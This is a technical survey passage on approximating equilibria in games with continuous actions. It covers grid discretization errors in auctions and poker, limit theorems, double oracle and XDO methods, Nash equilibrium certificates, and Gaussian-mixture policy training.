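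Li and colleagues tested RL-CFR against their own copy of ReBeL, a program that combines learned values with subgame solving. Both programs used the same value network, trained with the standard bets, so only the choice of bets differed. RL-CFR won by 64 mbb per hand over 600,000 hands. It also beat Slumbot by 84 mbb per hand, while the copy of ReBeL beat Slumbot by 18.

RL-CFR still won when its opponent had a larger fixed set of bets. It beat a version with six fixed bet sizes plus all-in by 23 mbb per hand, while needing about two thirds of the running time. It also won by 21 mbb per hand against a version that solved the subgame with three different sets of bets and used the best, which took three times as long.

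The improvement in exploitability was smaller. In more than 10,000 random positions from the last betting round, RL-CFR's exploitability averaged 17 mbb per hand and the ReBeL copy's averaged 20. The training reward comes from subgames in which both players have a limited choice of later bets, so it does not measure exploitability. A set of bets can raise the value of such a subgame partly because the opponent's best reply is missing from it.

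## Jumps in payoff, many dimensions and the limits of grids

In no-limit poker, payoffs change gradually with the size of a bet, but the subtrees after different bets do not match. A sealed-bid auction ends once the bids are in, so it has no later subtrees to match, but even the smallest increase in a bid can change who wins and make payoffs jump.

### When a slightly higher bid wins

Suppose two bidders each value an object at 1 and submit a sealed bid between 0 and 1. The higher bidder wins and pays their own bid, and a coin toss settles ties. A bid of 0.001 against a bid of 0 earns 0.999. On a grid of multiples of 0.1, both bids round to 0, and the same bidder earns 0.5 on average. A finer grid does not remove this error, because bids close enough to 0 still round to 0 and tie. The largest payoff error is therefore 1/2 for every spacing, and Theorem 2 gives a bound of 1, the full value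 of the object.

The actual loss does shrink as the grid gets finer. With a spacing of 0.1, one equilibrium of the grid game has both players bidding 0.8. Each earns 0.1 on average, and bidding 0.9 would earn the same. In the continuous auction, a bidder could offer slightly more than 0.8 and earn almost 0.2, a gain of almost 0.1. With a spacing of 0.01, the corresponding bids are 0.98 and the gain is just under 0.01.

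The proof for Lipschitz payoffs rounds a deviation to the nearest grid point, but in a first-price auction it is better to round up. Suppose the rivals bid only on a grid with spacing *h*, and let *b*′ be the next grid bid above a deviation *b*. Bidding *b*′ beats every rival bid that *b* beats and costs at most *h* more. It may also tie with a rival at *b*′, which does no harm unless *b*′ exceeds the bidder's value. In that case *b* would have earned less than *h*, and bidding 0 never loses money. A bidder therefore gains at most *h* by leaving the grid.

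Uncertainty about the rival can also remove the jump from a bidder's expected payoff. If the rival's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the rival bids half of it, a bid *b* of up to 0.5 wins with probability 2*b*. A bidder with value 0.8 then expects to earn 0.32 by bidding 0.40 and 0.315 by bidding 0.45. The actual payoff still jumps at each possible rival bid, but each of those bids has probability zero. The payoff error does not reflect this, because it is a maximum over the players' moves instead of an average.

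Rounding up no longer works if losing can be better than winning. Suppose two objects are sold one after the other, and a bidder who wants only one expects a rival to bid 0.60 or 0.61 for the first, with equal probability. If the bidder loses to 0.60, competition for the second object is strong and the bidder earns nothing, but after a loss to 0.61 it is weak and the bidder earns 0.9.

| Bid | Payoff if the rival bids 0.60 | Payoff if the rival bids 0.61 | Average |
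|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Just over 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.645 | 0.52 |
| 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The best bid lies between two grid points and earns 0.10 more than any bid on the grid. The gain would still be 0.10 if the grid spacing and the gap between the rival's two bids were both only 0.0001. These rival bids need not be part of an equilibrium, but a proof for sequential auctions would have to deal with such cases.

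### Checking strategies in auctions with several stages

Pieroth, Kohring and Bichler (2023), in *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests*, do not use a grid to find their strategies. They train neural networks that turn a bidder's information into a bid, by having the networks play against each other. They use a grid only afterwards, to estimate how much a player could gain by deviating:

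1. Divide the player's possible signals (such as private values or earlier prices) and actions into grids, with a precision *D*.
2. Simulate many games against the opponents' learned strategies.
3. Find the best strategy that takes one grid action for all the signals in a cell.
4. Subtract the learned strategy's payoff from this strategy's payoff.

Their theorem shows that, as first the number of simulations and then *D* go to infinity, the limit of the estimate is at least as large as the gain from any deterministic deviation that is Lipschitz continuous in the player's signals. It assumes that signals and actions lie in bounded intervals, that payoffs are continuous, and that the opponents' strategies, the signals and the probabilities of chance events are Lipschitz continuous in whatever they depend on. The theorem does not quantify the error for a particular *D*.

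Pieroth and colleagues show why the opponents' strategies must satisfy a condition. Suppose a follower responds with 1 if the leader chooses exactly √2 and with −1 otherwise, and the leader's payoff equals the response. A grid of fractions never contains √2, so the verifier puts the leader's best payoff at −1 however fine the grid is. Sampling has the same limitation. Marchesi, Trovò and Gatti (2019), in *Learning Probably Approximately Correct Maximin Strategies in Simulation-Based Games*, write that guarantees for infinitely many strategies require some regularity of the payoffs, and they assume that the payoff function is drawn from a Gaussian process.

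Auctions of indivisible objects violate the conditions on payoffs and signals, so Pieroth and colleagues tested the verifier on one with a known equilibrium. Three bidders with uniformly distributed values compete for two identical objects, sold one after the other, and each wants only one. In equilibrium, where the true loss is zero, they bid a third of their value in the first stage and half in the second. With few simulations the verifier overestimated the loss, because it picks whichever strategy did best in the sample. With many simulations the estimate was negative, because strategies on a coarse grid earn less than the equilibrium strategy. The estimate approached zero as the grid became finer.

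Most of their results use *D* = 64 and about two million simulated games. In the auction with two objects, the better of two learning methods had an estimated loss of 0.0003, against an equilibrium payoff of 0.25. With four objects and five bidders, the same method's estimated loss was −0.0016. A true loss cannot be negative, so the verifier's error must have been at least 0.0016 in that case.

The verifier has also supported a result that theory had not predicted. When the winner of each object pays the second-highest bid, training repeatedly led two of three identical bidders to bid more than the third in the first stage. The verifier estimated losses below 0.001, and Pieroth and colleagues found no earlier report of such an equilibrium.

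### What a limit theorem guarantees

Economists have mostly asked whether equilibria on finer and finer grids approach an equilibrium of the continuous game. In *Limit Games and Limit Equilibria*, Fudenberg and Levine (1986) gave a necessary and sufficient condition for equilibria of a game to be limits of ε-equilibria of games with fewer strategies. Dilmé (2023) explains in *Approximability of Infinite Games* that Fudenberg and Levine measured distances between strategies in a way that makes payoffs uniformly continuous, so two bids are close only if they earn nearly the same whatever the rivals do. Bids of 0.50 and 0.51 are far apart by this measure because a rival may bid 0.505, and bids of 0.500 and 0.501 are far apart for the same reason. No finite grid has a bid close to every possible bid, so this approach does not cover the auction.

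Dilmé instead looks for games in which the limits do not depend on the choice of grids, and gives two conditions that are sufficient together:

- For every strategy profile, any sequence of ever finer grids must contain profiles whose strategies and payoffs approach those of the original profile.
- If a player can profitably deviate from one sequence of profiles, then on any other sequence of grids, some player must be able to profitably deviate from any sequence of profiles with the same limiting strategies and payoffs.

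Many auctions, price competition between firms and wars of attrition satisfy both conditions. A one-player game does not satisfy both if the player earns *s* for choosing a rational number *s* between 0 and 1, and −*s* for choosing an irrational one. As the grid gets finer, the best choice approaches 1 if the grid points are rational and 0 if they are irrational. *Strategic Approximations of Discontinuous Games* addresses the choice of points. It gives conditions under which there is a countable set of strategies such that, if the finite games eventually include each of them, every limit of the finite games' equilibria is an equilibrium of the infinite game.

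A limit theorem establishes only that the loss goes to zero as the grid spacing *h* does, which is true of a loss of *h* and of a loss of 1/ln(1/*h*). At a spacing of 0.001, these losses are 0.001 and 0.14. Someone who has to choose *h* therefore needs a bound with a rate, such as the bound of *h* for the one-stage auction.

Dilmé (2026), in *Nash Equilibria as Limits of Equilibria of Nearby Finite Games*, proves a result in the other direction. In a one-shot game with bounded payoffs and compact action sets, every Nash equilibrium is the limit of ε-equilibria on finite sets of actions, with ε going to zero. Dilmé draws many actions at random from each player's equilibrium strategy and adds *n* other actions to which the player could deviate. With enough draws, in at least one sample no player can gain more than 2/*n* by switching to another action in the finite set.

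For two players with payoffs between −1 and 1, the proof's inequality requires about 17,900 draws per player to reduce this possible gain to 0.1. This count does not depend on the number of dimensions or on how smooth the payoffs are. But drawing the actions requires already knowing the equilibrium, and an action outside the finite set may still earn more.

Dilmé also shows that exact equilibria on grids can miss an equilibrium even when payoffs are continuous. In the example, each action's small gain against one opposing action cancels its small loss against another. On a finite grid, the finest available action keeps its gain, but the opposing action that causes its loss may be missing.

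Equilibrium refinements depend more on the grid. One way to define perfect equilibrium in an infinite game is to allow small mistakes in finite versions of the game and take the limit. According to Dilmé, the set of equilibria obtained this way can depend on the choice of grids, even when payoffs are continuous.

### Subgame perfection on finer grids

In a game with several moves, a strategy specifies a response to every possible history, so strategies on different grids are hard to compare. Hellwig and Leininger therefore distinguish strategies from equilibrium paths, the actions that players actually take. Some subsequence of the paths always converges, but its limit need not be an equilibrium path. They resolved this problem for games of perfect information, in which players see every earlier move. According to Harris, they showed that every limit of subgame-perfect equilibrium paths on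 ever finer grids is an equilibrium path of the continuous game.

The strategies may not have a useful limit. If the grid includes 0.5, the buyer who values the object at 0.5 is indifferent at that price and may refuse it, so in one equilibrium the seller asks for one step less and the buyer accepts. As the grid gets finer, the price approaches 0.5. A sale at 0.5 is also an equilibrium path of the continuous game, if the buyer accepts 0.5. But on every such grid the buyer's strategy is to refuse 0.5, and if the buyer accepts only prices below 0.5 in the continuous game, the seller has no best price.

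*Subgame perfect equilibrium in continuous games of perfect information* (Hellwig, Leininger and colleagues, 1990) later gave an elementary approach to the existence of subgame perfect equilibria and to approximation by finite games.

With simultaneous moves, information can disappear in the limit. In Harris's dog race, the referees agree on a winner by seeing which greyhound was faster. If the punters inject a total of 0.01, each greyhound finishes within 0.01 of time 1/2 with probability 0.80, and if they inject 0.0001, the probability rises to 0.998. The referees can tell the greyhounds apart however close their times are, but not when the injection is zero.

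The public random signal makes up for this. Harris proves that when grids approximate the game continuously, every limit of their subgame-perfect equilibrium paths is an equilibrium path of the continuous game with signals. The same holds for every limit of subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium paths. Robson and colleagues argue that adding the signal is the smallest robust change to subgame perfection that restores the existence of equilibrium in this class of games.

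Chance moves within the game can make the extra signal unnecessary. Barelli and Duggan (2021), in *Subgame-perfect equilibrium in games with almost perfect information*, show that if no single outcome of a chance move has positive probability, then for any subgame-perfect equilibrium that uses the signal, there is another equilibrium that gives every player the same payoff without it.

### Information that exists only on the grid

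*Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* traces many of these failures to information that changes abruptly with the players' actions. In one example, player one chooses a number *a* between 0 and 1 while player two chooses *b*, which is 0 or 1. Player one then sees the product *ab* and guesses *b*. Player one loses *a*, and if the guess is wrong, player one loses another 1 and player two earns 1.

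Any positive *a* reveals *b*, so player one wants the smallest positive number, which does not exist, and the game has no Nash equilibrium. On a grid with spacing 0.01, player one chooses 0.01 and player two picks at random. In the continuous game, player one could gain almost 0.01 by choosing a smaller positive number, so these strategies form a 0.01-Nash equilibrium even though no exact equilibrium exists.

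*Perfect Conditional ε-Equilibria of Multi-Stage Games with Infinite Sets of Signals* (Myerson and Reny, 2020) gives an example in which every grid leads to a large loss. Chance picks state 1 with probability 1/4 and state 2 with probability 3/4. Player one chooses *x* between 0 and 1 without seeing the state. Player two sees *x* in state 1 and *x*² in state 2, then guesses the state. Player two earns 1 for a correct guess, and player one earns 1 whenever player two guesses state 1.

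On the grid 0, 0.1, …, 1, player one can choose 0.9. Player two then sees 0.9 only if the state is 1, because no grid point has 0.9 as its square, and sees 0.81 only if the state is 2. This choice earns player one 1/4. Myerson and Reny show that player one earns 1/4 in every subgame-perfect equilibrium on any finite grid with at least one point strictly between 0 and 1.

In the continuous game, player one can choose √0.9, about 0.949. In state 2, player two then sees 0.9 and guesses "state 1", so player one earns at least 3/4. Player one therefore gains at least 1/2 by deviating. The same is true for every finite grid, because no finite grid contains the square root of its largest point below 1.

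Player one earns nothing in any Nash equilibrium of the continuous game. Let *v* be player one's equilibrium payoff, and let *q*(*s*) be the probability that player two guesses "state 1" after seeing *s*.

1. By choosing √*s*, player one earns at least ¾*q*(*s*). So *q*(*s*) is at most 4*v*/3 for every *s*.
2. Player two therefore guesses "state 1" correctly with probability at most ¼ × 4*v*/3 = *v*/3.
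3. Player two could always guess "state 2" instead, so in equilibrium wrong guesses of "state 1" cannot be more likely than correct ones.
4. Player one's payoff *v* is the total probability of both, which is at most 2*v*/3. This is possible only if *v* is 0.

The payoffs depend only on the state and the guess, so rounding *x* causes no payoff error. It also changes no chance probability, so the formula in Theorem 2 would give a bound of zero despite the loss. The theorem does not apply because the continuous game has an information set containing *x* = 0.9 in state 1 and *x* = 0.949 in state 2. Player two has partial information about *x*, which Kroer and Sandholm's conditions do not allow in this form.

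Myerson and Reny found no general method for building good finite approximations, so they define a refinement directly in the infinite game. In a conditional ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε on average by deviating after any set of signals with positive probability. In a perfect conditional ε-equilibrium, this must also hold when the strategies and chance are perturbed by ever smaller amounts, in a family of perturbations that eventually gives any particular action positive probability. Such equilibria exist in a large class of games, and all are subgame-perfect ε-equilibria. In finite games where every chance outcome has positive probability, their limits as ε goes to zero are exactly the sequential equilibria. In infinite games the strategies may have no limit, so Myerson and Reny take limits of outcome probabilities instead.

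Noise makes the problem easier. *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* considers games in which players see noisy signals whose probability densities vary continuously with earlier actions. In these games, sequential equilibria exist as ordinary strategies. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, for example, moving the centre of a signal by 0.005 changes the probabilities by a total of about 0.04, so a small change in an action can no longer reveal a state with certainty. But this class excludes games in which players see a continuous action, such as a price, exactly.

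A game with finitely many actions may also lack an approximate equilibrium if chance can pick from a continuum of states. Hellman's *A Game with No Bayesian Approximate Equilibria* constructs an example with two players who have two actions each. For small enough ε, no grid on the states can produce an ε-equilibrium of this game, because none exists.

### Grids in several dimensions

An action may consist of several numbers, such as bids on different objects. A grid with spacing *h* in each of *d* dimensions has about (1/*h*)^*d* points. The distance to the nearest grid point also grows with *d*, because an action can be off in every coordinate at once. The corner of a cell of width *h* is *h*√*d*/2 from the cell's midpoint.

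The table shows what this means for actions between 0 and 1 in each dimension, if payoffs are Lipschitz continuous in straight-line distance. The last column gives the size of the cubic grid that keeps every action within 0.05 of a grid point, as ten points do in one dimension.

| Dimensions | Points with 10 per dimension | Largest distance to a point | Points for a distance of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
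| 1 | 10 | 0.05 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.07 | 225 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.09 | 5,832 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.11 | 6.4 million |
| 10 | 10 billion | 0.16 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |

A better arrangement of points helps only a little. In five dimensions, a ball of radius 0.05 has a volume of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, so covering the unit cube takes more than 600,000 points, however they are arranged.

These numbers are for a single decision. If a player receives a new one-dimensional signal and takes a one-dimensional action at every stage, and remembers them all, the remembered history grows by two dimensions per stage. With 64 cells in each dimension, the player has 64 situations to tell apart at the first stage, 262,144 at the second and about a billion at the third. Pieroth and colleagues report that their verifier takes about two minutes for two-stage games and about five hours for a similar game with four stages.

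### Unbounded states and exact equilibria

A game's states may also be continuous and have several dimensions. In the stochastic games that Mavroforas and Roosta study, the state includes coordinates for every player. Covering the range from −5 to 5 with a spacing of 0.1 takes about 100 points in one dimension and 100 million in four. Their method also has to learn how actions affect the next state from a single continuing run of the game. It repeatedly updates a statistical model of the transitions, solves a finite version of the game and plays the solution.

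The finite-game step comes with only a limit theorem, but Mavroforas and Roosta do prove an explicit bound for errors in the transition model. Suppose rewards lie between −*M* and *M*, each step multiplies the weight of future rewards by γ, and two models predict the next state with errors of the same standard deviation σ. If their average predictions never differ by more than Δ, the value of any fixed strategy profile differs between the models by at most

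γ*M*Δ / ((1 − γ)²σ).

With γ = 0.9 and *M* = 1, the bound is 90Δ/σ. Values in this game lie between −10 and 10, and a bound of 0.09 requires predictions accurate to a thousandth of the noise.

Two nearly identical games can have very different equilibria, so the strategies may not converge even when the learned model is accurate. The convergence theorem therefore assumes that the solver returns similar equilibria when the learned model changes slightly.

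Peng and Peng compare approximate and exact equilibria by asking which axioms are needed to prove that each exists. They show that the existence of exact mixed equilibria in continuous games is equivalent to weak König's lemma, which states that every infinite binary tree has an infinite path. A weaker theory, which corresponds roughly to computable mathematics, is enough to prove the existence of approximate equilibria that use finitely many actions with rational probabilities.

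Even a one-player game shows the difference. Given an infinite binary tree, the player chooses an infinite sequence of zeros and ones and loses 2⁻ᵐ for every *m* such that the first *m* digits leave the tree. This payoff is Lipschitz continuous. A player who finds any 20-digit path in the tree and continues with zeros loses at most 2⁻²⁰, or about a millionth. Losing nothing requires an infinite path, and some computable infinite trees have no computable infinite path. In the games on those trees, a program can find an ε-equilibrium for any positive ε, but no program can compute an exact equilibrium, even a mixed one.

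## Choosing actions while solving, and doing without a grid

A grid fixes its points before anyone knows which actions matter, and it needs a great many points in several dimensions. Other methods choose the points while solving the game, or use no grid at all. Some bound the remaining loss whenever the user stops them. Others converge to an equilibrium without showing how close they are at a given time, and a few have neither guarantee when actions are continuous.

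### Moving the bet sizes

Brown and Sandholm (2014), in *Regret Transfer and Parameter Optimization*, keep the number of bets fixed and adjust their sizes. Solving the game from scratch for every size would take too long, so they transfer CFR's regrets from one size to the next. Suppose a player checks in 100 rounds. If the player had bluffed with a bet of *x* times the pot, the opponent would have folded in 60 rounds and called in 40. The regret for not bluffing is 60 − 40*x*. If the program stores 60 and −40 separately, it can change *x* from 1 to 1.2 and update the regret from 20 to 12 without replaying the rounds.

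The players chose their old strategies for different payoffs, so the new regrets may be larger than CFR would have allowed. Brown and Sandholm correct for this by giving the old rounds a lower weight. At a single decision with *A* actions and a payoff range of Δ, the weight of the first *T* rounds can be at most

*w* = Δ²*AT* / (sum of the squared positive regrets under the new payoffs).

After *T*′ further rounds, the bound on average regret is the same as after *wT* + *T*′ rounds from scratch. For example, with two actions, a range of 2 and 100 old rounds, the numerator is 800. If the squared regrets add up to 1,600, *w* is 0.5 and the old rounds count as 50.

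In a test on Leduc hold'em, CFR ran for a million iterations before the two bet sizes were raised from 2 and 4 to 2.1 and 4.1. Giving the old iterations a weight of 0.125 saved about 125,000 iterations. Carrying the regrets over at full weight helped at first but was eventually worse than starting again.

To improve a bet size, the algorithm solves the game with a slightly smaller size and with a slightly larger one. It moves towards whichever size gives the chosen player the higher value, then repeats with a smaller gap. For two-player zero-sum games whose payoffs are Lipschitz continuous in the bet sizes, Brown and Sandholm prove that the sizes converge to a local optimum and the strategies converge to an equilibrium of the game with those sizes.

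That guarantee holds only in the limit and only for the game in which these are the only bets. It does not limit what an opponent could win with other sizes. In Leduc hold'em, the second-round bet settled at 9.75 from three different starting values, and testing 41 fixed sizes gave the same answer. In no-limit Texas hold'em, the first raise settled at 0.77 times the pot, whereas Tartanian5, a 2012 competition program, used a raise equal to the pot. The theorem does not cover the Texas hold'em test, because the card abstraction had imperfect recall.

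### Adding actions without starting again

In 2015, Brown and Sandholm let the number of actions grow too. When they add an action after *T* rounds, they treat it as one that was always available but never chosen, so the regrets in the rest of the game stay the same. They must still decide how the opponent would have answered the new action. Any answer is consistent with the rounds so far, since nobody took the action, but random answers would be a poor choice because the player would then have a large regret for not exploiting them.

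Brown and Sandholm find better strategies and regrets for the new part of the tree by running CFR on a small auxiliary game. Wherever the new action is available in this game, the player either takes the average value earned there in the past or chooses the new action and plays on. Safe subgame solving in poker uses a similar choice. They prove that the new strategies and regrets, combined with the old ones, are exactly what some sequence of rounds in the larger game would have produced. Only the regret for the new action may exceed CFR's usual bound, and giving the earlier rounds less weight restores the guarantee.

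Adding an action makes every later round slower, so it should happen only when the action matters enough. Let *R* be the total regret over a player's information sets in the current abstraction, which has *N* nodes, and let *r* and *n* be the same quantities for the part to be added. The rule is to add it on the first round *T* at which

*R*/*N* < [*R* + (2 − 1/*T*)*r*] / (*N* + *n*).

Up to a common factor, the two sides of the inequality are the rates at which average regret falls per node visited, without the new part and with it. Under CFR, total regret grows roughly in proportion to √*T*, so average regret falls. Outside the abstraction, total regret is assumed to grow in proportion to *T*, so average regret stays the same until the action is added. Rearranging the inequality shows that the new part should be added once its regret per node exceeds about half that of the current abstraction.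 If the abstraction has 1,000 nodes and a total regret of 500, a part with 20 nodes should be added once its regret exceeds about 5.

Applying the rule requires the regret for actions outside the abstraction. One way to estimate it is to compute a best reply that starts with the missing action and multiply that reply's value by the number of rounds. This also works for a continuous range of bets if the opponent answers every bet in the range the same way and all the player's later payoffs are proportional to the bet, because the program can then evaluate the whole range at once. In such games it can also compute exploitability in the full, infinite game, so the user can check the strategy at any time.

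Brown and Sandholm argue that their method converges to an equilibrium of the full game, even one with infinitely many actions, because the rule must eventually add any action whose regret keeps growing in proportion to *T*. They give no rate of convergence. CFR's regret bound increases with the number of information sets and the number of actions, and in an infinite game both numbers may keep growing as the program runs.

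They tested the method on a version of Leduc hold'em in which a player can bet any amount from 1 to 100 per cent of the pot. The method started with only the smallest and largest bets and considered adding more every five rounds. They compared it with abstractions that had two, three or five fixed bet sizes. The exploitability of the fixed abstractions in the continuous game levelled off, while that of the growing abstraction kept falling, and its best version was less exploitable than all three throughout the run.

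That version multiplied the left side of the rule by 1.01 to allow for errors in the assumed growth rates. A factor of 1.1 worked about as well, but a factor of 2 did worse. In the example with 1,000 nodes, a factor of 1.01 raises the regret needed to add the 20-node part from 5 to about 7.6, and a factor of 2 raises it to 260. When the new part has the same structure as an existing one, regret transfer can replace the auxiliary game and takes almost no time. Regret transfer did worse in the experiment because the earlier rounds then needed more discounting.

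### Adding best replies

McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced the double oracle algorithm in 2003 for two-player zero-sum games. It solves a restricted game with a few strategies for each player, finds each player's best reply in the full game, and adds these replies to the restricted game. It repeats these steps until neither best reply earns more than the current strategy.

For example, consider a game in which a seeker and a hider each choose a point in [0, 1], and the seeker pays the hider the distance between the two points. Suppose both players start with only the point 0.3.

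| Round | Hider's points | Seeker's points | Hider's strategy guarantees | Seeker's strategy concedes at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.3, 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.3, 1 | 0.3, 1 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0, 0.3, 1 | 0.3, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The difference between the last two columns is the sum of the two players' possible gains, so the algorithm gives a bound in every round. The strategies are an exact equilibrium in the fourth round. The hider picks 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the seeker mixes 0.3 and 1 so that the seeker's average position is 0.5. A uniform grid of ten points left a loss of 0.05 in this game.

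Adam and colleagues proved in 2021 that double oracle converges in continuous two-player zero-sum games with compact strategy sets, and that it reaches any accuracy in finitely many rounds. As *Simultaneous incremental support adjustment and metagame solving* recounts, Kroupa and Votroubek later extended this to more players. The bound in each round is valid only if the best replies found are best over the whole continuum. In one-dimensional games, Adam and colleagues searched for them on a uniform grid. If the payoffs have Lipschitz constant *L* and no action is further than δ from that grid, the search may miss a gain of up to *L*δ for each player, so *L*δ per player must be added to the bound.

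For larger games, policy space response oracles (PSRO) use reinforcement learning to train an approximate best reply. The measured gains are only lower bounds on what a player could gain, because a better-trained reply might win more.

### Mixing at every information set

Double oracle and PSRO mix complete plans for the game, of which there can be very many. *XDO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which player one picks one of two games of rock-paper-scissors and both players then play it. A plan for player two names a move for each game, so there are nine plans. In 122 of 150 trials, PSRO had to add all nine. With ten games to pick from, there would be 59,049 plans but only 30 moves.

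Their algorithm, XDO (extensive-form double oracle), builds a restricted game tree instead. At each information set, a player may take any action that some earlier best reply took there, whatever they do elsewhere. In each round, XDO solves this tree with a method such as CFR, computes best replies in the full game and adds their actions to the tree. Every round except the last adds at least one action, so in a finite game the number of rounds is at most the number of information sets, counting those at the ends of the game. The known upper bound on rounds for PSRO grows exponentially with that number. If the solver is accurate to within ε₂ and the best replies to within ε₁, the final strategies form an (ε₁ + ε₂)-Nash equilibrium of the full game.

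In Leduc hold'em, PSRO was still more exploitable after 150 rounds than XDO was after seven. But each XDO round takes more computation, since it solves a larger restricted game. *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games* (2023) analyses a version of XDO that halves its error threshold each time it reaches the current one. Each halving quadruples the number of CFR rounds needed, so ten halvings multiply it by about a million. In the worst case, the total computation grows exponentially with the number of information sets. After visiting more than a million information sets in a sequential resource-allocation game, XDO was still much more exploitable than a variant that computes best replies at regular intervals.

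XDO's bound on the number of rounds is useless when actions are continuous, because the number of information sets is infinite. McAleer and colleagues also built a neural version that chooses at each decision which of its earlier best responses to follow. They tested it on a game with continuous actions in two or 16 dimensions. It beat PSRO in both cases and a grid-based method in two dimensions. In 16 dimensions, a grid with ten points per dimension would have 10¹⁶ points. McAleer and colleagues know of no convergence guarantee for continuous actions, and they estimated exploitability by training an opponent.

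### A fixed number of moving points

The restricted games in double oracle methods keep growing. In *Simultaneous incremental support adjustment and metagame solving*, Martin and Sandholm (2024) instead give each player a fixed number of points and a probability for each. At every step, they change the probabilities slightly to reduce exploitability in the restricted game and move the points slightly to raise their payoffs against the opponent's current strategy. The point that does best has the most influence on how the points move, but the others also move, which gives them some chance to improve. The method uses constant memory and never has to solve the restricted game completely or find a global best reply.

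Martin and Sandholm have no general convergence proof. They show that exploitability is a convex function of the probabilities in two-player zero-sum games, so small steps can find the right probabilities if the points stay fixed. This does not cover the case where the points also move. The method also gives no bound while it runs, because a local optimum may not be a global one.

All the tests used one-shot games. In one, a seeker on [−1, 1] pays a hider the square of the distance between them, and in equilibrium the hider picks −1 or 1 at random. The method converged when the hider had at least two points. In other games the equilibrium spreads over an interval or surface, and more points gave a better approximation.

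For auctions, the tests replaced the jump in payoff with a smooth curve. In the two-player version, a bid 0.01 higher than its rival wins with probability 0.55 rather than 1. The tests therefore measured exploitability in a smoothed auction, where slightly outbidding a rival brings little benefit.

### Certificates for a partly explored tree

Checking a strategy usually means computing best replies in the full game, which may be too large to search. Zhang and Sandholm (2020), in *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games*, found a way to prove that a strategy is close to equilibrium without looking at the whole tree. They replace each unexplored part with a lower and an upper limit on player one's payoff there. In a two-player zero-sum game, this gives two finite games:

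1. In the first, player one receives the lower limit at every unexplored part. Let *a* be its value. Player one's equilibrium strategy for this game earns at least *a* in the original, because no real payoff is below its lower limit.
2. In the second, player one receives the upper limit. Let *b* be its value. Player two's equilibrium strategy for this game keeps player one to at most *b* in the original.

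The two strategies therefore form a (*b* − *a*)-Nash equilibrium of the original game, whatever the players do in the unexplored parts. The explored tree and the strategies together are called a certificate, which can be checked in time proportional to its size.

Suppose player one can take a payoff of 3 or enter an unexplored branch where payoffs lie between 0 and 4. Then *a* is 3 and *b* is 4, so the remaining error is at most 1. If a little exploration shows that player two can hold the payoff in that branch to 2, *b* falls to 3. Taking 3 is then provably optimal, even though most of the branch remains unexplored.

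Zhang and Sandholm's algorithm uses an optimistic strategy for each player, taking player one's from the game with the upper limits and player two's from the game with the lower limits. It then expands every unexplored node that these two strategies reach together. If there are none, it has found an exact equilibrium. The table shows how much of each game the algorithm had explored when it found one. In Goofspiel, the players use numbered cards to bid for prizes.

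| Game | Nodes | Share in the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, 6 cards, visible bids | 2.0 million | 1.1% |
| Goofspiel, 6 cards, hidden bids | 2.0 million | 13.3% |
| Goofspiel, 5 cards, hidden bids, random prize order | 8.5 million | 21.7% |
| Leduc hold'em, 13 ranks, at most 12 raises in a row | 3.6 million | 9.4% |

The rules in the Leduc test allowed unlimited raises, so the game is infinitely long and its payoffs are unbounded. The algorithm never explored beyond 12 raises in a row, yet the resulting strategies are an exact equilibrium of the infinite game. Each decision in this game has only a few moves, however. The method adds all of a node's children when it expands the node, so as it stands it cannot handle a continuous range of bets.

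Small certificates do not always exist. If two players repeatedly play matching pennies and only player two learns the other's move in each round, a certificate for small ε has to include almost the whole tree. Even finding a certificate close to the smallest possible size is NP-hard.

Unlike a bound given in advance, a certificate requires only limits on unexplored payoffs, and its ε applies to the strategies the algorithm found. A designer can use an advance bound to choose the number of grid points, but must run the certificate algorithm to learn how much of the tree it has to explore to make ε small.

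The first paper assumes that the program can look up any node and its chance probabilities. Zhang and Sandholm (2020), in *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games*, need only a simulator that plays the game from the start. Because they estimate chance probabilities from the games played, they widen the payoff limits to allow for sampling error, and the certificate is correct with high probability rather than with certainty. For example, if the explored tree has ten chance moves, a two-way chance move that occurs in every game widens the limits by about 3.4 per cent of the payoff range in each direction after 10,000 games.

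The error shrinks in proportion to √(log *t*/*t*), where *t* is the number of games played. This rate is provably the best that an algorithm with this kind of guarantee can achieve in general. In tests on Goofspiel and Leduc hold'em, the bound fell below the full range of payoffs, which is the trivial bound, after fewer games than the game tree has nodes.

### Strategies made of Gaussians

*Regularized Policy Gradient with Learned Mixtures of Gaussians for Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, September 2026) proposes a method that stores no finite list of actions. At each decision, a neural network gives the means and standard deviations of several Gaussian distributions and the probability of choosing each. The player picks one distribution and draws an action from it. The program trains the network by playing against itself and gradually adjusting these numbers to raise its payoff.

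Such training can fail even in a simple game. Suppose player one picks *x* to make *xy* large and player two picks *y* to make it small, so that the equilibrium is at 0 for both. If both players repeatedly move by a tenth of their gradient, they circle the equilibrium and get 0.5 per cent further away with every step.

Kubíček and colleagues therefore add a penalty for moving away from a reference strategy. If the penalty pulls each player back with a force equal to twice their distance from the reference, the players settle at a point 0.89 times as far from equilibrium as the reference is. The program makes this point the new reference and repeats. After 20 repetitions, the distance from equilibrium is about a tenth of what it was at the start.

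They prove a bound for one-shot games in which each player uses a single Gaussian with standard deviation σ_min. The game must be convex-concave, meaning that player one's payoff is concave in their own action and convex in player two's. If the program solves each penalised problem exactly, the strategies converge, and the sum of the two players' possible gains is at most

(M₁ + M₂)σ_min²/2,

where M₁ and M₂ are the largest absolute second derivatives of the payoff in each player's action. For example, if player one earns *y*² − *x*² and σ_min is 0.1, the bound is 2 × 0.01 = 0.02. The loss reaches this bound, because both players aim at 0 and each would gain 0.01 by playing exactly 0.

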